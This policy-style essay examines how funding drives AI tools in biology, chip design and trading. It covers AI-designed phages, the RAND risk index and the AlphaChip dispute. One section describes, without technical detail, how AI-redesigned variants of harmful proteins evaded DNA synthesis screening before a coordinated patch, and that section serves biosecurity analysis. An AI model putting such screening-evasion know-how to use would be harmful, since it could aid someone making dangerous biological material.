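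Only 16 of the nearly 300 AI-designed phages worked at all. Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) describes these 16 as exceptionally good killers, which wrongly suggests that the others worked less well. A 6% success rate is still impressive for a genome with 11 genes that all have to function together, since a mistake in almost any of them could kill the phage.

Sources disagree about how new the phages are. Pappas reports in the Scientific American article *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that they are more than 90% similar to existing ones. Hie told Stanford that the model wrote each genome in a single pass and that his team "didn't add anything". But Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) mentions that the team first gave the model extra training on thousands of related phage genomes. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026),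 eukaryote, a blogger with an academic background in phages, compares this to training a chatbot on poems that include 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, giving it the first line, and then announcing that it can write poetry.

The comparison to paraphrasing a poem is a little harsh, because a badly altered genome usually doesn't work at all. But eukaryote is right that the AI in the study reworked a small, familiar genome rather than inventing a virus from scratch. The phage study doesn't overturn the US National Academies' 2025 conclusion that no available AI tool could design a working new virus from scratch, largely because the necessary data didn't exist.

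As a precaution, Evo 2's builders also left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, and found that this made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. Arc says the output was "effectively random" when they tried to get the model to produce proteins from dangerous viruses. No law required any of this, as Pappas points out, and anyone can download and modify the model.

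Hie defends the open release by arguing that it speeds up medical research and that natural pathogens are a greater risk than AI designs because they are easier to obtain and produce. That is probably true of Evo 2 but may not be true of its successors. Allison Berke, an engineer at the research organisation RAND, told Pappas that nobody has a good idea of how quickly the ability to design viruses is improving. Researchers also don't know whether a model needs data about a particular virus to design a similar one, or could do so using more general data. If it needs the specific data, restricting access to them could work well. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and his colleagues have proposed tiers of access modelled on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens.

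### A hole in DNA screening, and its repair

A genome or protein designed on a computer is only information until somebody makes the DNA. Scientists usually order DNA from specialist companies, many of which voluntarily check whether an order could yield something dangerous. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) calls DNA synthesis a choke point for this reason and tests whether AI-designed proteins could get past the checks.

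The screening software that DNA companies relied on mostly looked for similarity to known dangerous sequences. But proteins with different sequences can have nearly the same shape and may do the same job. Researchers used open-source protein design software to produce thousands of versions of harmful proteins with altered sequences, and the screening software could not detect them reliably.

Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes how the company's scientists then spent ten months working quietly with outside partners on a patch, using a process modeled on how software companies handle security flaws. DNA companies around the world had the patch by the time *Science* published the study in October 2025. The patched tools caught, on average, about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

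The team did all of this by computer simulation. Heavily altered proteins often stop working, so nobody knows how many of the reworded versions would have been toxic. The study therefore measured a weakness in the checks but did not demonstrate a new weapon. It also tested only proteins, and the patch may not cover every kind of design that future tools produce.

The repair is an encouraging example of differential development, because defenders found the hole and fixed it before anyone is known to have used it. Because the patch was software, companies could install it within months, without the trials and factories a vaccine needs. The study also cost far less than the billions investors have put into drug design, and the defenders used the same free tools an attacker might have used.

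### Counting the tools that cause concern

These three studies are demonstrations, chosen because they are striking. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced a broader survey, the Global Risk Index, in 2025. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, reports that the researchers found 1,131 tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of how pathogens interact with their hosts. They assessed 57 leading tools on potential contribution to misuse, maturity and availability, and combined the results into a score.

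| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), a summary of a report backed by more than 30 countries, repeats the 23% figure without much context, as the share of high-performing biological AI tools with "misuse potential". The figure covers only the 57 tools that the researchers picked for being at the frontier, 5% of those they found, but is easy to misread as a share of all biological AI. The 13 red tools are about 1% of the full list, although the other 1,074 didn't get the same assessment and some of them might also have rated red.

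The index also rates capabilities only on paper, so a red rating means that a tool deserves closer study and doesn't show that anyone could cause harm with it. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* states that existing assessments are mostly static. This is a serious weakness because most of the leading tools had appeared within the 18 months before the research. RAND is building an observatory that will keep the ratings up to date, with public summaries and more detailed assessments for governments. It also plans a calculator for developers to estimate the risk of their own tools.

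Over 60% of the red tools, or at least eight of the 13, are open source. The 57 leading tools come from 24 countries, and many biological tools need only modest computing power and public data. A company that hoped to earn back a large investment would be unlikely to give its product away, so these figures suggest that much of the field is driven by something other than sales.

### Who paid for the main tools

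The origins of individual systems support that guess, with some important exceptions.

| System | What it does | Main sources of money | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | Predicts the effects of mutations and designs DNA | Philanthropy, through the Arc Institute; computing from NVIDIA | Open |
| RFdiffusion | Designs new proteins | Government grants, philanthropy and gifts from companies | Open |
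| ESM3 | Predicts and designs proteins | Venture investors | Smallest version open |
| IsoDDE | Designs drugs | Alphabet and outside investors | Closed |

The Arc Institute built Evo 2 with NVIDIA and several universities. Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, helped set up the institute, donates to it and is a co-author of the Evo 2 paper. The phage study received money from Arc, the US National Science Foundation, a Stanford institute and two scholarship programmes, and listed no drug company among its funders.

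NVIDIA's role in Evo 2 is harder to classify, but it reflects an indirect kind of commercial demand. The company gave the Evo 2 scientists access to 2,000 of its H100 chips. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $96,000 a day, a lot for a university laboratory and almost nothing for NVIDIA. NVIDIA charged nobody for Evo 2, but it sells the chips needed to run models like it and offers Evo 2 through its own platform for biologists. It therefore had a reason to make the model popular, which happens faster when a model is free.

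RFdiffusion came from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which has long relied on public grants and philanthropy. Larger commercial funding came later, as it did with AlphaFold. Xaira Therapeutics, a drug company that Baker co-founded, launched in 2024 with more than $1 billion, and several of RFdiffusion's developers joined it.

ESM3 initially seems to fit the revenue explanation best, but the project moved from venture funding to philanthropy within a year and a half. Former Meta researchers founded EvolutionaryScale to build the model and raised $142 million in 2024, partly from Amazon and NVIDIA's venture arm. Investors putting in that much presumably expected paying customers. In late 2025 the team joined Biohub, the research organisation that Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg fund. Perhaps general protein models are hard to sell when good ones are free.

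This list may understate the role of commercial demand, which could have been enough to produce protein design tools even if it was not the actual cause. Science funders care about proteins and genomes largely because of their medical uses, and many academics hope to start companies. If public money had ended, the drug industry might have paid for similar tools a few years later, and ESM3 shows that investors were willing to fund an attempt.

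The objection is much weaker for phages. No profitable phage business was waiting for Evo 2, and no commercial rival produced a working AI-designed phage first. The objection also doesn't explain why Arc released Evo 2 openly. Academics gain a reputation when other people use their work, and funders and journals often expect them to share it. Arc advertises that scientists have cited the Evo 2 preprint more than 200 times and downloaded the models more than 100,000 times. A company, by contrast, loses a sale or helps a competitor when someone downloads its model without paying.

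Commercial incentives may make some capabilities related to biological hazards less available to the public. Isomorphic Labs keeps IsoDDE to itself and its partners for business reasons, so members of the public cannot modify it. This is not a reliable safeguard, because the company could start selling access at any time, and secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to find problems. But a plan to reduce biological risk only by restraining commercial laboratories would miss most of the tools on RAND's red list.

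Getting developers to follow voluntary rules would also be difficult. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* notes that a handful of companies produce the leading language models, while a fairly large number of research groups in different countries produce biological tools. GovAI also doubts that the computing power used to train a biological tool is a good indicator of how dangerous it is. Rules that apply only above a computing threshold could therefore miss dangerous tools.

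Commercial demand has a stronger influence through general-purpose models. Biological design tools are usually awkward to use because the user has to know which question to ask, prepare the input, judge the output and plan laboratory work. This need for expertise has been a barrier to misuse. Companies are now spending enormous sums on AI agents that can do many of these tasks for any paying customer, and most of their customers have no interest in biology. Zakaria warns that connecting design tools to such agents could lower the barriers to misuse, even when the tools haven't changed.

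The companies that build the agents are aware of this. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) concentrates on tools that contribute to biological design and engineering, especially when agents use them. If the combination of agents and tools turns out to be the main danger, science funders will have paid for the tools and the market for the agents. A grant-maker may have funded a specialised tool years ago on the sensible assumption that only specialists could use it, and a software company may make it usable by non-specialists while trying to sell a better office assistant.

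### Private money for protection

Some companies also pay for research on protection. Microsoft, which doesn't sell DNA, led the screening study, and DNA suppliers took part. One of them, Integrated DNA Technologies, tells customers about its role on its website, which suggests it sees some commercial value in a reputation for care. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, another supplier, helped write the study. He says in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that everyone in the business has "a vested interest" in legitimate use.

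He is right about that interest, but it's unlikely to lead to enough screening. A DNA company that screens its orders pays for all the checks and annoys customers whose harmless orders it delays, while the benefit goes to everyone who might have been harmed. Suppose ten companies sell DNA and nine of them screen perfectly. A malicious buyer needs only the tenth, which may also be the cheapest. The other nine companies' spending therefore buys much less safety than it would if the tenth screened too.

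A legal requirement would fix part of this by imposing the same cost on every supplier. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called for one in a commentary published alongside the phage study. In the United States, a bipartisan bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would require DNA companies to screen orders and verify customers' identities. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomes the bill but reports that some analysts worry it relies on matching sequences against lists. The Microsoft study showed why that may not be enough, and NTI wants screening to also consider what a sequence would do.

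Much of the work on such safeguards depends on philanthropy. Severance, O'Prey and colleagues (2025) write in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* that their exercise on AI and biology would not have been possible without Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also supported Baker's protein design work. The same donor has thus helped pay for both a powerful design capability and research on keeping such capabilities safe, which shows that much of the money for both can come from outside the market.

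Vaccines attract far more private money than screening once there is a disease to sell them against. Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine brought in nearly $38 billion in 2022. A vaccine for an outbreak that may never happen has hardly any private buyers, so developing one can depend on money from governments and foundations. The US government had promised Moderna more than $700 million to develop vaccines against flu strains that might cause a pandemic, but cancelled the award in May 2025. Moderna then sought other funding for late-stage work on its bird flu vaccine. In December 2025, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which governments and foundations finance, agreed to provide up to $54 million for the final trial.

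Hie argues that models like Evo 2 will strengthen defences against both natural pandemics and deliberate attacks. They may well make it cheaper to design a vaccine or treatment, but design is a small part of the total cost, and AI doesn't create a customer for the finished product. Phage treatments could sell poorly even though the patients already exist, because doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve to slow the spread of resistance. Achaogen, an American company, won approval for a new antibiotic against resistant infections in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April.

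## Chip design, from AlphaChip to Ricursive

Chip companies have as much reason as drug companies to pay for better design tools. A chip for one of the newest manufacturing processes takes 18 to 36 months to design, and a 3-nanometre design costs $600 million to $650 million, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*. Human labour accounts for 50% to 70% of that cost. Sequoia has invested in Ricursive, which wants to automate this work, so it has a motive to overstate the cost. But even if the true cost is half as much, a tool that cut labour by a tenth would save at least $15 million per chip.

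Some customers can also build the tools themselves. Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), so it can capture nearly all the savings from a better design tool (near-perfect appropriability) without selling it. AlphaChip, Google's AI system for arranging the parts of a chip, came out of this situation. Specialists have argued for years about whether it beats human designers.

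### Placing blocks on a grid

The most advanced processors have well over 100 billion transistors (SiliconANGLE, *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI*, 2026), so engineers work with larger pieces. Standard cells are tiny logic circuits, and one design may use millions of them. Macros are much bigger ready-made blocks, such as memory arrays. Macro placement means deciding where on the chip the macros go, and everything else has to fit around them. If two blocks that exchange a lot of data are far apart, they need long wires between them, which slow the signals and waste power. If too many wires must pass through the same gap, they may not fit.

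Trying every layout is hopeless because there are roughly 10^59 ways to put just 20 blocks on a 30-by-30 grid, and real designs can have hundreds of blocks.

AlphaChip treats the problem as a board game for one player. Software first divides the chip into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters. AlphaChip then places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a square. After the last macro is down, another program arranges the clusters around them and calculates a score:

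cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion.

The three terms are scaled estimates of wire length, density (how crowded the layout is) and congestion (how heavily the wires would use the available space). A lower cost is better, so AlphaChip's reward is the negative of the cost. On Ariane, a small open-source processor with 133 macros, Google reported 0.098 for wire length, 0.511 for density and 0.868 for congestion, for a total cost of about 0.79.

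Pre-training AlphaChip on other chip designs improves its results. In Google's tests on Ariane, a version without pre-training needed 48 hours to come close to what a pre-trained version produced in six hours.

The rules of Go define winning, but AlphaChip's cost function is only a quick approximation of what a chipmaker wants, which is a small chip that runs fast on little power. Measuring size, speed and power use properly requires a commercial tool to position every standard cell and route every wire, which takes far too long to repeat for each of the many thousands of layouts AlphaChip tries in training.

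### The case for "superhuman"

Google's researchers published the method in *Nature* in 2021, writing that in under six hours it produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Google made a stronger claim in September 2024, when its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, announced the name AlphaChip and wrote that its "superhuman chip layouts" were in hardware around the world. *Updates Spark Uproar*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts the new round of criticism that the announcement set off.

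The best evidence for Google's side is in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), a reply to the critics by three of AlphaChip's creators. Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in its v5e TPU, 15 in v5p and 25 in Trillium, plus seven in a general data-centre processor. The Taiwanese chip company MediaTek also extended the method for its own chips. Goldie and colleagues say AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew with each TPU generation.

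Critics suggested that Google might have used inferior layouts to make its research look good. This is hard to believe of a multibillion-dollar project, and Goldie and colleagues recall that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts. But Google's use of the layouts in a product shows only that they were good enough and convenient, so better ones may have been possible.

A blind test from May 2020 is more relevant. The engineer responsible for each of 20 TPU blocks ranked competing layouts without knowing who or what had made them, using final quality measures rather than the score AlphaChip was trained to optimize. A panel of seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip produced the best layout most often, followed by human experts and then commercial software. It beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties.

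Google ran this test itself, on its own designs, and outsiders can't repeat it. The software companies' standard licences forbid customers to publish comparisons, so Google couldn't name the tools. Chip companies therefore have little public evidence to go on when choosing between design tools, which is an example of Arrow's point that buyers struggle to judge information before they pay for it.

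### The independent retest

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) have tried hardest to check the claim independently. In 2023 they concluded that human designers and an older search method did better than AlphaChip, and they repeated the work on a larger scale in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025).

They did so because Goldie and colleagues had raised several objections to the first attempt. The UCSD team had skipped pre-training, which Goldie and colleagues compared to testing a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. It had also used about a twentieth as many processes as Google to collect training experience, stopped some training runs too early and tested on designs for old manufacturing technologies. For the new version, Cheng and colleagues used the pre-trained model that Google had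 released in 2024, collected experience with 256 processes instead of 26, doubled the recommended length of training and added 7-nanometre designs.

They compared AlphaChip with several alternatives, including human experts, a commercial placement tool from Cadence and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s. In simulated annealing, a program starts with a layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two blocks. It keeps changes that improve the layout and, to avoid getting stuck, occasionally accepts one that makes it worse, though less often as the search goes on. The UCSD version runs 80 searches at once and periodically replaces the worse layouts with copies of the best eight.

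The results for BlackParrot, a processor with 220 macros, show why the argument has been so confusing. "Late signals" is the total time by which signals miss their deadlines, and lower is better in every column.

| Method | AlphaChip's cost | Wire (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Late signals (nanoseconds) | Computing (processor-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip from scratch | 1.06 | 47.8 | 4,822 | 1,203 | 19,068 |
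| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.97 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.88 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 | 896 |
| Cadence's tool | 1.02 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 1.26 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 | – |

The human layout has the worst cost score in the table but beats both versions of AlphaChip on wire length, power and timing. Cadence's tool does about as well as the humans and used roughly one eight-thousandth as much computing as pre-trained AlphaChip.

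BlackParrot is an extreme case of a wider pattern. The team tested three designs in three manufacturing technologies. Pre-trained AlphaChip beat the human experts on cost in all nine tests, but on the two larger designs, the humans did better on the final measures in five of six tests. Simulated annealing beat pre-trained AlphaChip on cost in six of the nine tests and on wire length in seven, although AlphaChip had better timing in more than half. Cadence's tool needed the least wire in eight of the nine tests.

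Cheng and colleagues also pre-trained their own model on altered copies of the design they wanted to place. It did worse than Google's model on Ariane, and neither pre-trained model reached a good layout much faster than a model trained from scratch. Pre-training did help on an enlarged Ariane with 532 macros, where training from scratch failed. But on that design too, simulated annealing found a layout with shorter wiring and a better score on the placement objective in 10 hours than Google's model did in 189.

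To test how well the cost predicts a good chip, the team compared rankings of 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane. In any pair, the layout with the lower cost also had less wire about 70% of the time. For late signals, the figure was about 55%, barely better than chance. All 30 layouts had fairly low costs, and the cost is probably better at separating good layouts from terrible ones. But a claim to be superhuman depends on the difference between a good layout and an excellent one.

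AlphaChip's defenders still have some arguments. The UCSD team used half as many experience-collecting processes and graphics chips as Google, though it cites Google's documentation to argue that this mainly affects speed. None of the test designs is a TPU block, and a system trained on TPU blocks may well perform best on other TPU blocks. Both sides also have professional or commercial interests in the dispute. Andrew Kahng, a senior member of the UCSD team, helped create one of the placement programs that Google claimed to have beaten, and another prominent critic, Igor Markov, worked at Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Two of the three people who wrote the reply have since founded a company on the strength of AlphaChip. *Nature* investigated the original paper and let it stand in 2024 with an addendum, but as of November 2025 no outside group had published a successful reproduction.

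AlphaChip is superhuman at optimising its own objective function, and it may also have been better than Google's engineers at laying out TPU blocks. But the evidence is against it on public designs and final measures, where an ordinary commercial product that Cadence had sold since 2019 did best.

### Learning the score from experts

The revenue account predicts that a rich industry with a poor automatic score will pay for a better one, and this has happened in chip design. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a project of Nanjing University and the Chinese technology company Huawei, attributes the gap between AI and human experts to the score. Experts leave room for power lines, avoid awkward notches between blocks and keep related parts together, and nobody has managed to turn all of this into a formula.

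The team therefore had a model learn the score from finished layouts. They took 50 expert-assisted layouts of a single chip and broke each one into a sequence of moves, as if the expert had placed the blocks one by one. One version of the model learned to score each expert move higher than a random legal move from the same position. The other inferred a score that would rate the expert's whole sequence of moves highly, and it worked better on new chips. The team then trained a placement program on the learned score instead of on wire length.

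On a test chip called superblue1, a program trained on wire length used 139 metres of wire, compared with 122 when the same program used the better learned score and 108 for the expert. The learned score also cut late signals by almost half, but they were still a third worse than the expert's. On a version of Ariane, the program trained on wire length used less wire than the expert but had worse timing, so reducing wire length did not ensure better timing.

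Chen and colleagues describe their results on these two chips as comparable to an expert's, which is generous given those gaps. On seven other chips, their method beat the other automatic methods they tested on most measures, but they didn't compare it with AlphaChip or with experts there. The learned score also generalizes poorly. When the expert's move was compared with several random ones, it scored best 78% of the time on the chip used for training, but only 38% of the time on a very different one.

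More expert layouts would probably help, but chip design has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank. Modern designs are trade secrets, and the ones researchers can use freely are mostly for manufacturing processes that are many years old. Google, Huawei and other large chip designers can each learn from their own private archives, but they won't share them, so the industry's wealth hasn't solved the data problem.

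### What investors are buying

The dispute over AlphaChip has not discouraged investors. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led AlphaChip's development, left Google and started Ricursive Intelligence. The company raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation less than two months after its public launch, according to a January announcement by its law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026). Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round, and NVIDIA's venture arm and Sequoia also invested.

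Chahal, Mhatre and Cader (2026) explain in *Investing in Ricursive Intelligence* that Lightspeed is paying for a platform that covers the whole design process and drastically shortens it, so that companies can develop AI models together with the chips that run them. Placement is one step in that process, and a slightly better tool for it wouldn't be worth $4 billion. Engineers also have to decide what the chip should do, describe its circuits in code, and check that the circuits behave as intended (verification).

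Other startups are working on different steps of chip design. Vinci predicts how a chip will heat up, bend and warp before anyone makes it. It raised $250 million at a $1.5 billion valuation in October, according to *Chip simulation startup Vinci raises $250m at a $1.5bn valuation* (Dina, 2026). Vinci says its model runs up to 1,000 times faster than conventional simulation with no loss of accuracy. It had two pilot deployments with customers and hoped to reach 20. Architect Labs, which raised $24 million in June, wants to let companies order a custom chip without employing chip designers. Its backers include Jeff Dean, according to *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design* (Dina, 2026).

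These companies compete with firms that already have the customers. SiliconANGLE notes that Synopsys and Cadence sell AI features that automate manual design work and speed up later steps, such as checking whether a factory can make the chip. The established firms' newest products are agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) lists Cadence's ChipStack AI Super Agent and a set of agents from Siemens for its Questa One verification software.

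The revenue account explains the amount of effort in chip design well, but it explains the results less well. Chip design has wealthy customers, and it has attracted hundreds of millions of dollars in new investment in a single year, in addition to the established firms' own spending. Yet five years after Google's paper, that demand had still not produced a placement system that was clearly better than human experts on public tests.

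### A chip company trains a language model

AlphaChip can only place blocks. It can't write the code that describes a circuit or work out why a test failed. Language models can do both, at least to some extent, and researchers have been moving towards them. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of automated chip design, covers a growing collection of such systems. One of them, ChipNeMo, consists of existing language models given extra training on chip-design material.

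Ricursive also trained a language model from scratch to run its chip-design platform. In November 2026 it released a general-purpose variant, Ripple-65B Preview, which anyone can download, modify and use commercially. The model has 65 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* puts the full cost of research and development, including failed experiments and the final training run, at $32 million. That is about a ninth of what the company had raised in January.

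Ripple scored 80.5 on TerminalBench 2.1, which tests whether an AI agent can complete programming jobs at the command line. This was the best result for any American model with downloadable weights, slightly ahead of Reflection's Beam, which scored 80.1 and has almost eight times as many parameters. Ricursive Intelligence estimates that Beam cost ten times as much to develop as Ripple. On tests other than those of programming agents, Ripple trails another open model, Inkling 2 Small, according to Le Fil IA's *Ripple-65B Preview* (2026), a summary of press coverage.

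It makes sense that a chip company ended up with a programming model, because most of the work before placement is a kind of programming. Engineers write circuits in specialised languages, write tests for them, run design software and read its error messages. The company trained Ripple on extra code and then on long tasks. An agent that can find a fault in a circuit description can presumably find one in a payroll system too, so a general-purpose version took little extra work once the chip version existed.

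In this case, demand for a narrow product apparently paid for a general-purpose model. Investors funded Ricursive to speed up chip design, and the company released a general-purpose model that anyone can download for free. TrustList's *Ripple-65B Preview* (2026) lists the price of renting it as $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) As with IsoDDE, the version that customers might pay for, here the one for chip design, remains private.

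One example shouldn't be given too much weight, for several reasons. Investors paid for Ripple in the hope of future sales, so it isn't evidence that chip-design customers will cover the cost. Ricursive also calls itself an AI lab that builds "self-improving systems", and its founders may have wanted a general-purpose model anyway. Some of the groundwork also came from outside the market. The company began its small-scale experiments with a recipe from Olmo, a fully open family of models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, though Ricursive says its changes eventually made the recipe up to 16 times more efficient at learning code.

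Money also flows the other way, probably in much larger amounts, because people who pay for language models to write emails or software are unknowingly funding a chip-design tool. OpenAI uses its own models to help design a custom chip, and SiliconANGLE points out that Anthropic's Claude can automate some electrical engineering. Ricursive therefore has to use its $32 million to develop something that the large AI companies won't soon offer as a by-product, and its best chance may be the private data of the chipmakers it works with.

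Not every rich industry is moving in this direction, since trading firms still train their own narrow models. But where this does happen, the buyer has less influence over what gets built. A chip company that paid for AlphaChip got a better way to lay out chips, while one that pays for a language model also lowers the price of tools for people it never considered. For example, a charity can start from Ripple to build a model that helps mediate disputes, and a criminal can start from it to build one that breaks into computers.

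### Faster chips speed up everything

Chip design tools pose a less direct hazard than biological design tools, which could help someone make a poison. Better chip layouts make computing cheaper, which helps people train and run AI of every kind, including harmful kinds.

This acceleration is the purpose of Ricursive's business. Goldie told Converge Digest that slow chip design "is holding back the field" and that her company could speed up progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* also describes chip design as the critical bottleneck for AI. The proposed mechanism is a loop in which AI designs better chips, better AI is trained on those chips, and that AI designs the next ones.

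How much the loop matters depends on which part of design improves. Better layouts alone would do little. On BlackParrot, the best layout used only 3% less power than pre-trained AlphaChip's, and savings of that size don't change what AI can do. Shorter design times could matter more. If computing per dollar rises 30% a year (an invented figure), getting every chip a year sooner gives AI developers 30% more computing for the same money. That gain lasts but doesn't grow. For progress to keep accelerating, each generation of AI would have to cut design time by more than the previous generation did. Design is also only part of the wait for more computing, and better design software doesn't speed up the construction of factories or power stations.

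A general speed-up helps both attackers and defenders, but whether it is harmless depends on what the defenders are waiting for. In the earlier example, a virus-design tool is due in 18 months and a DNA-screening system in 24, which leaves an exposed period of six months. If cheaper computing cuts a quarter off both times, they arrive after 13.5 and 18 months, and the exposed period shrinks to 4.5 months. But if half of the screening system's 24 months is spent passing a law, computing can speed up only the other half. Screening then arrives after 21 months, and the exposed period grows to 7.5 months.

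Many protective measures include a slow step like that, such as a clinical trial, a new factory or an agreement between governments. Dangerous uses can have slow steps too. Making a poison, for example, still requires a laboratory. Faster chips therefore won't always favour the attacker, but they are most likely to when the harmful work happens entirely on computers and the protective work doesn't.

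No customer has a reason to pay for the difference. A chipmaker that buys a faster design process gets its product to market sooner, and nobody is charged for any time that lawmakers or vaccine factories lose. Governments already treat some of this technology as sensitive, and Google had to check AlphaChip's code against export controls before publishing it in 2022. Those rules can limit which countries get a design tool, but they don't slow the companies that are allowed to have it.

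## Price forecasting and advertising

Trading firms and advertising platforms build AI for their own use, so they avoid the difficulty Arrow described in selling information. They also own much of the data, see results quickly and keep the gain. These two industries have some of the largest narrow AI systems, as we would expect if revenue decides which systems get built. The quality of these systems is harder to judge, because the companies publish little that an outsider could check.

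### Why a small edge pays

Only a small part of most price movements follows a repeating pattern (the signal), and the rest is random fluctuation (noise). *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Market Making*, a 2026 presentation by the London trading firm XTX Markets, compares detecting the signal to hearing a whisper in a hurricane.

A forecaster can make a lot of money while being wrong nearly half the time. Suppose one predicts the direction of a price correctly 51% of the time and stakes one unit on each prediction at even odds. Each bet gains 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 units on average. The standard deviation measures how far results typically fall from the average. It is about 1 unit for a single bet, since every bet wins or loses a whole unit. Over n independent bets, the expected gain is 0.02n and the standard deviation is about √n.

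| Bets | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | Practically certain |

After 100 bets, a forecaster with a tiny edge looks much like someone tossing a coin, but over a million bets luck hardly affects the overall result. A firm with such an edge therefore wants to trade as many things as possible, as often as possible.

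A trading cost of 0.03 units per bet would turn the expected gain of 200 into an expected loss of 100. The bets also have to be independent. If 10,000 shares all fall on the same interest-rate news, betting on each of them is closer to making one large bet.

Scale also increases income. XTX trades about $250 billion a day. If it kept a thousandth of 1% of that (an illustrative figure), it would earn $2.5 million a day, or more than $600 million a year.

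Profit is an automatic score that arrives quickly and needs no human judge, but the profit from one trade is almost no evidence of whether a forecast was good. Even with 10,000 past bets per strategy, a firm that tests 1,000 worthless strategies should expect about 23 of them to gain 200 units or more by luck, which is as much as the real 51% forecaster expects to make. XTX warns that a powerful model can learn pure noise and look excellent on old data. The signal also changes over time, so a firm can't solve the problem just by collecting a longer history.

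### Data centres for traders

Trading firms have responded by buying a lot of computing power. XTX Markets says it forecasts the prices of over 53,000 financial instruments, with more than 25,000 graphics chips (GPUs) and over an exabyte (a million terabytes) of storage. It has 300 employees, so it has more than 80 chips per employee. Part of the business is market making, which means offering to buy and sell at any time and earning the small gap between the two prices. A market maker with poor forecasts will keep buying from people who know the price is about to fall.

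In January 2025, XTX Markets (2025) announced that it would invest over €1 billion in data centres at Kajaani in Finland, because it needed more computing than it could lease. It planned five buildings, the first with 22.5 megawatts of power for computers. The first building is now running, according to ServerNews' *Квант-трейдеры XTX Markets запустили в Финляндии собственный ЦОД мощностью 22,5 МВт* (2026). XTX has spent more than €400 million so far and expects to open the second building in 2027 and the third in 2028.

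In April 2026, Jane Street, an American trading firm, committed about $6 billion to rent computing from CoreWeave, a cloud company, and bought $1 billion of its shares. Jane Street said in the joint announcement that it wanted to train "large, complex models on massive volumes of noisy data" (CoreWeave, 2026). A second contract, with Crusoe, is worth around $13 billion over five years, according to Reuters' *Crusoe signs $13 billion AI cloud deal with Jane Street* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources.

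Jane Street made $10.3 billion of profit in the first quarter of 2026, according to the newsletter Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI*. At that rate, its CoreWeave commitment comes to less than two months' profit. A trading firm can use the profit from one model to pay for a bigger one, whereas Isomorphic Labs still relies mostly on investors' money.

The systems clearly beat humans on speed and breadth, since no human could produce 53,000 forecasts at once, but none of this evidence proves that their forecasts are more accurate. Trading models have no public contest like CASP, and a firm that found a real edge would be foolish to publish it. Profits are weak evidence of accuracy because they also depend on fast connections, capital, good staff and market turbulence. The spending does show that people with a lot of their own money at stake expect better models to be profitable.

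XTX thinks the cost of computing could become a massive barrier to entry and leave only a few firms able to compete on the main exchanges. XTX would clearly benefit if potential rivals believed this, but the worry is reasonable, and XTX itself warns that having so few participants could make markets fragile.

### When private gain exceeds public value

In most of the cases so far, the builder collects only part of what a system is worth to society, but in trading the builder can collect more than the system is worth. Suppose a firm's model predicts a price change one second before everyone else and earns $10 million from it. Most of that may come from people who sold a second too early. Society gets a correct price one second sooner, which might be worth almost nothing, and appropriability would then be far above 100%.

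Arrow expected markets to underinvest in research. *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, published by the economist Jack Hirshleifer in 1971, showed that they can also overinvest when information mainly moves wealth from one person to another. Trading models do have some public benefits. Competition between market makers can make it cheaper for a pension fund to buy shares, and accurate prices help direct money to better companies. Nobody has shown that these benefits are large enough to match the billions of dollars spent on computing.

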